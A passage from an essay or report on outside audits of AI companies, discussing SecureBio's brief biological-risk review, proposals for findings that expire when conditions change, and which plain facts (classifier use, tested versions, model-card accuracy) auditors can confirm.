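Skilled auditors are also scarce, and models change quickly. SecureBio had 18 days to examine one kind of risk in one model. A thorough audit of a whole company would take much longer, and a change to the model or its safeguards could outdate its conclusions within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, withdraw the findings when those conditions change, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. That would be better than a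 certificate with no expiry date, but it would require continuous access, which companies are likely to resist more than one-time access.

Arnold and colleagues warned in 2018 that compulsory outside validation might lock in the wrong requirements before anyone knew which ones improved safety. That is still a reasonable argument against making one biological test compulsory, because the existing tests can establish so little. It is a much weaker argument against checking plain facts. Even without a settled theory of biological risk, an auditor can confirm that a classifier was running, that a company tested the version it released, or that the results in its card match those in its files.
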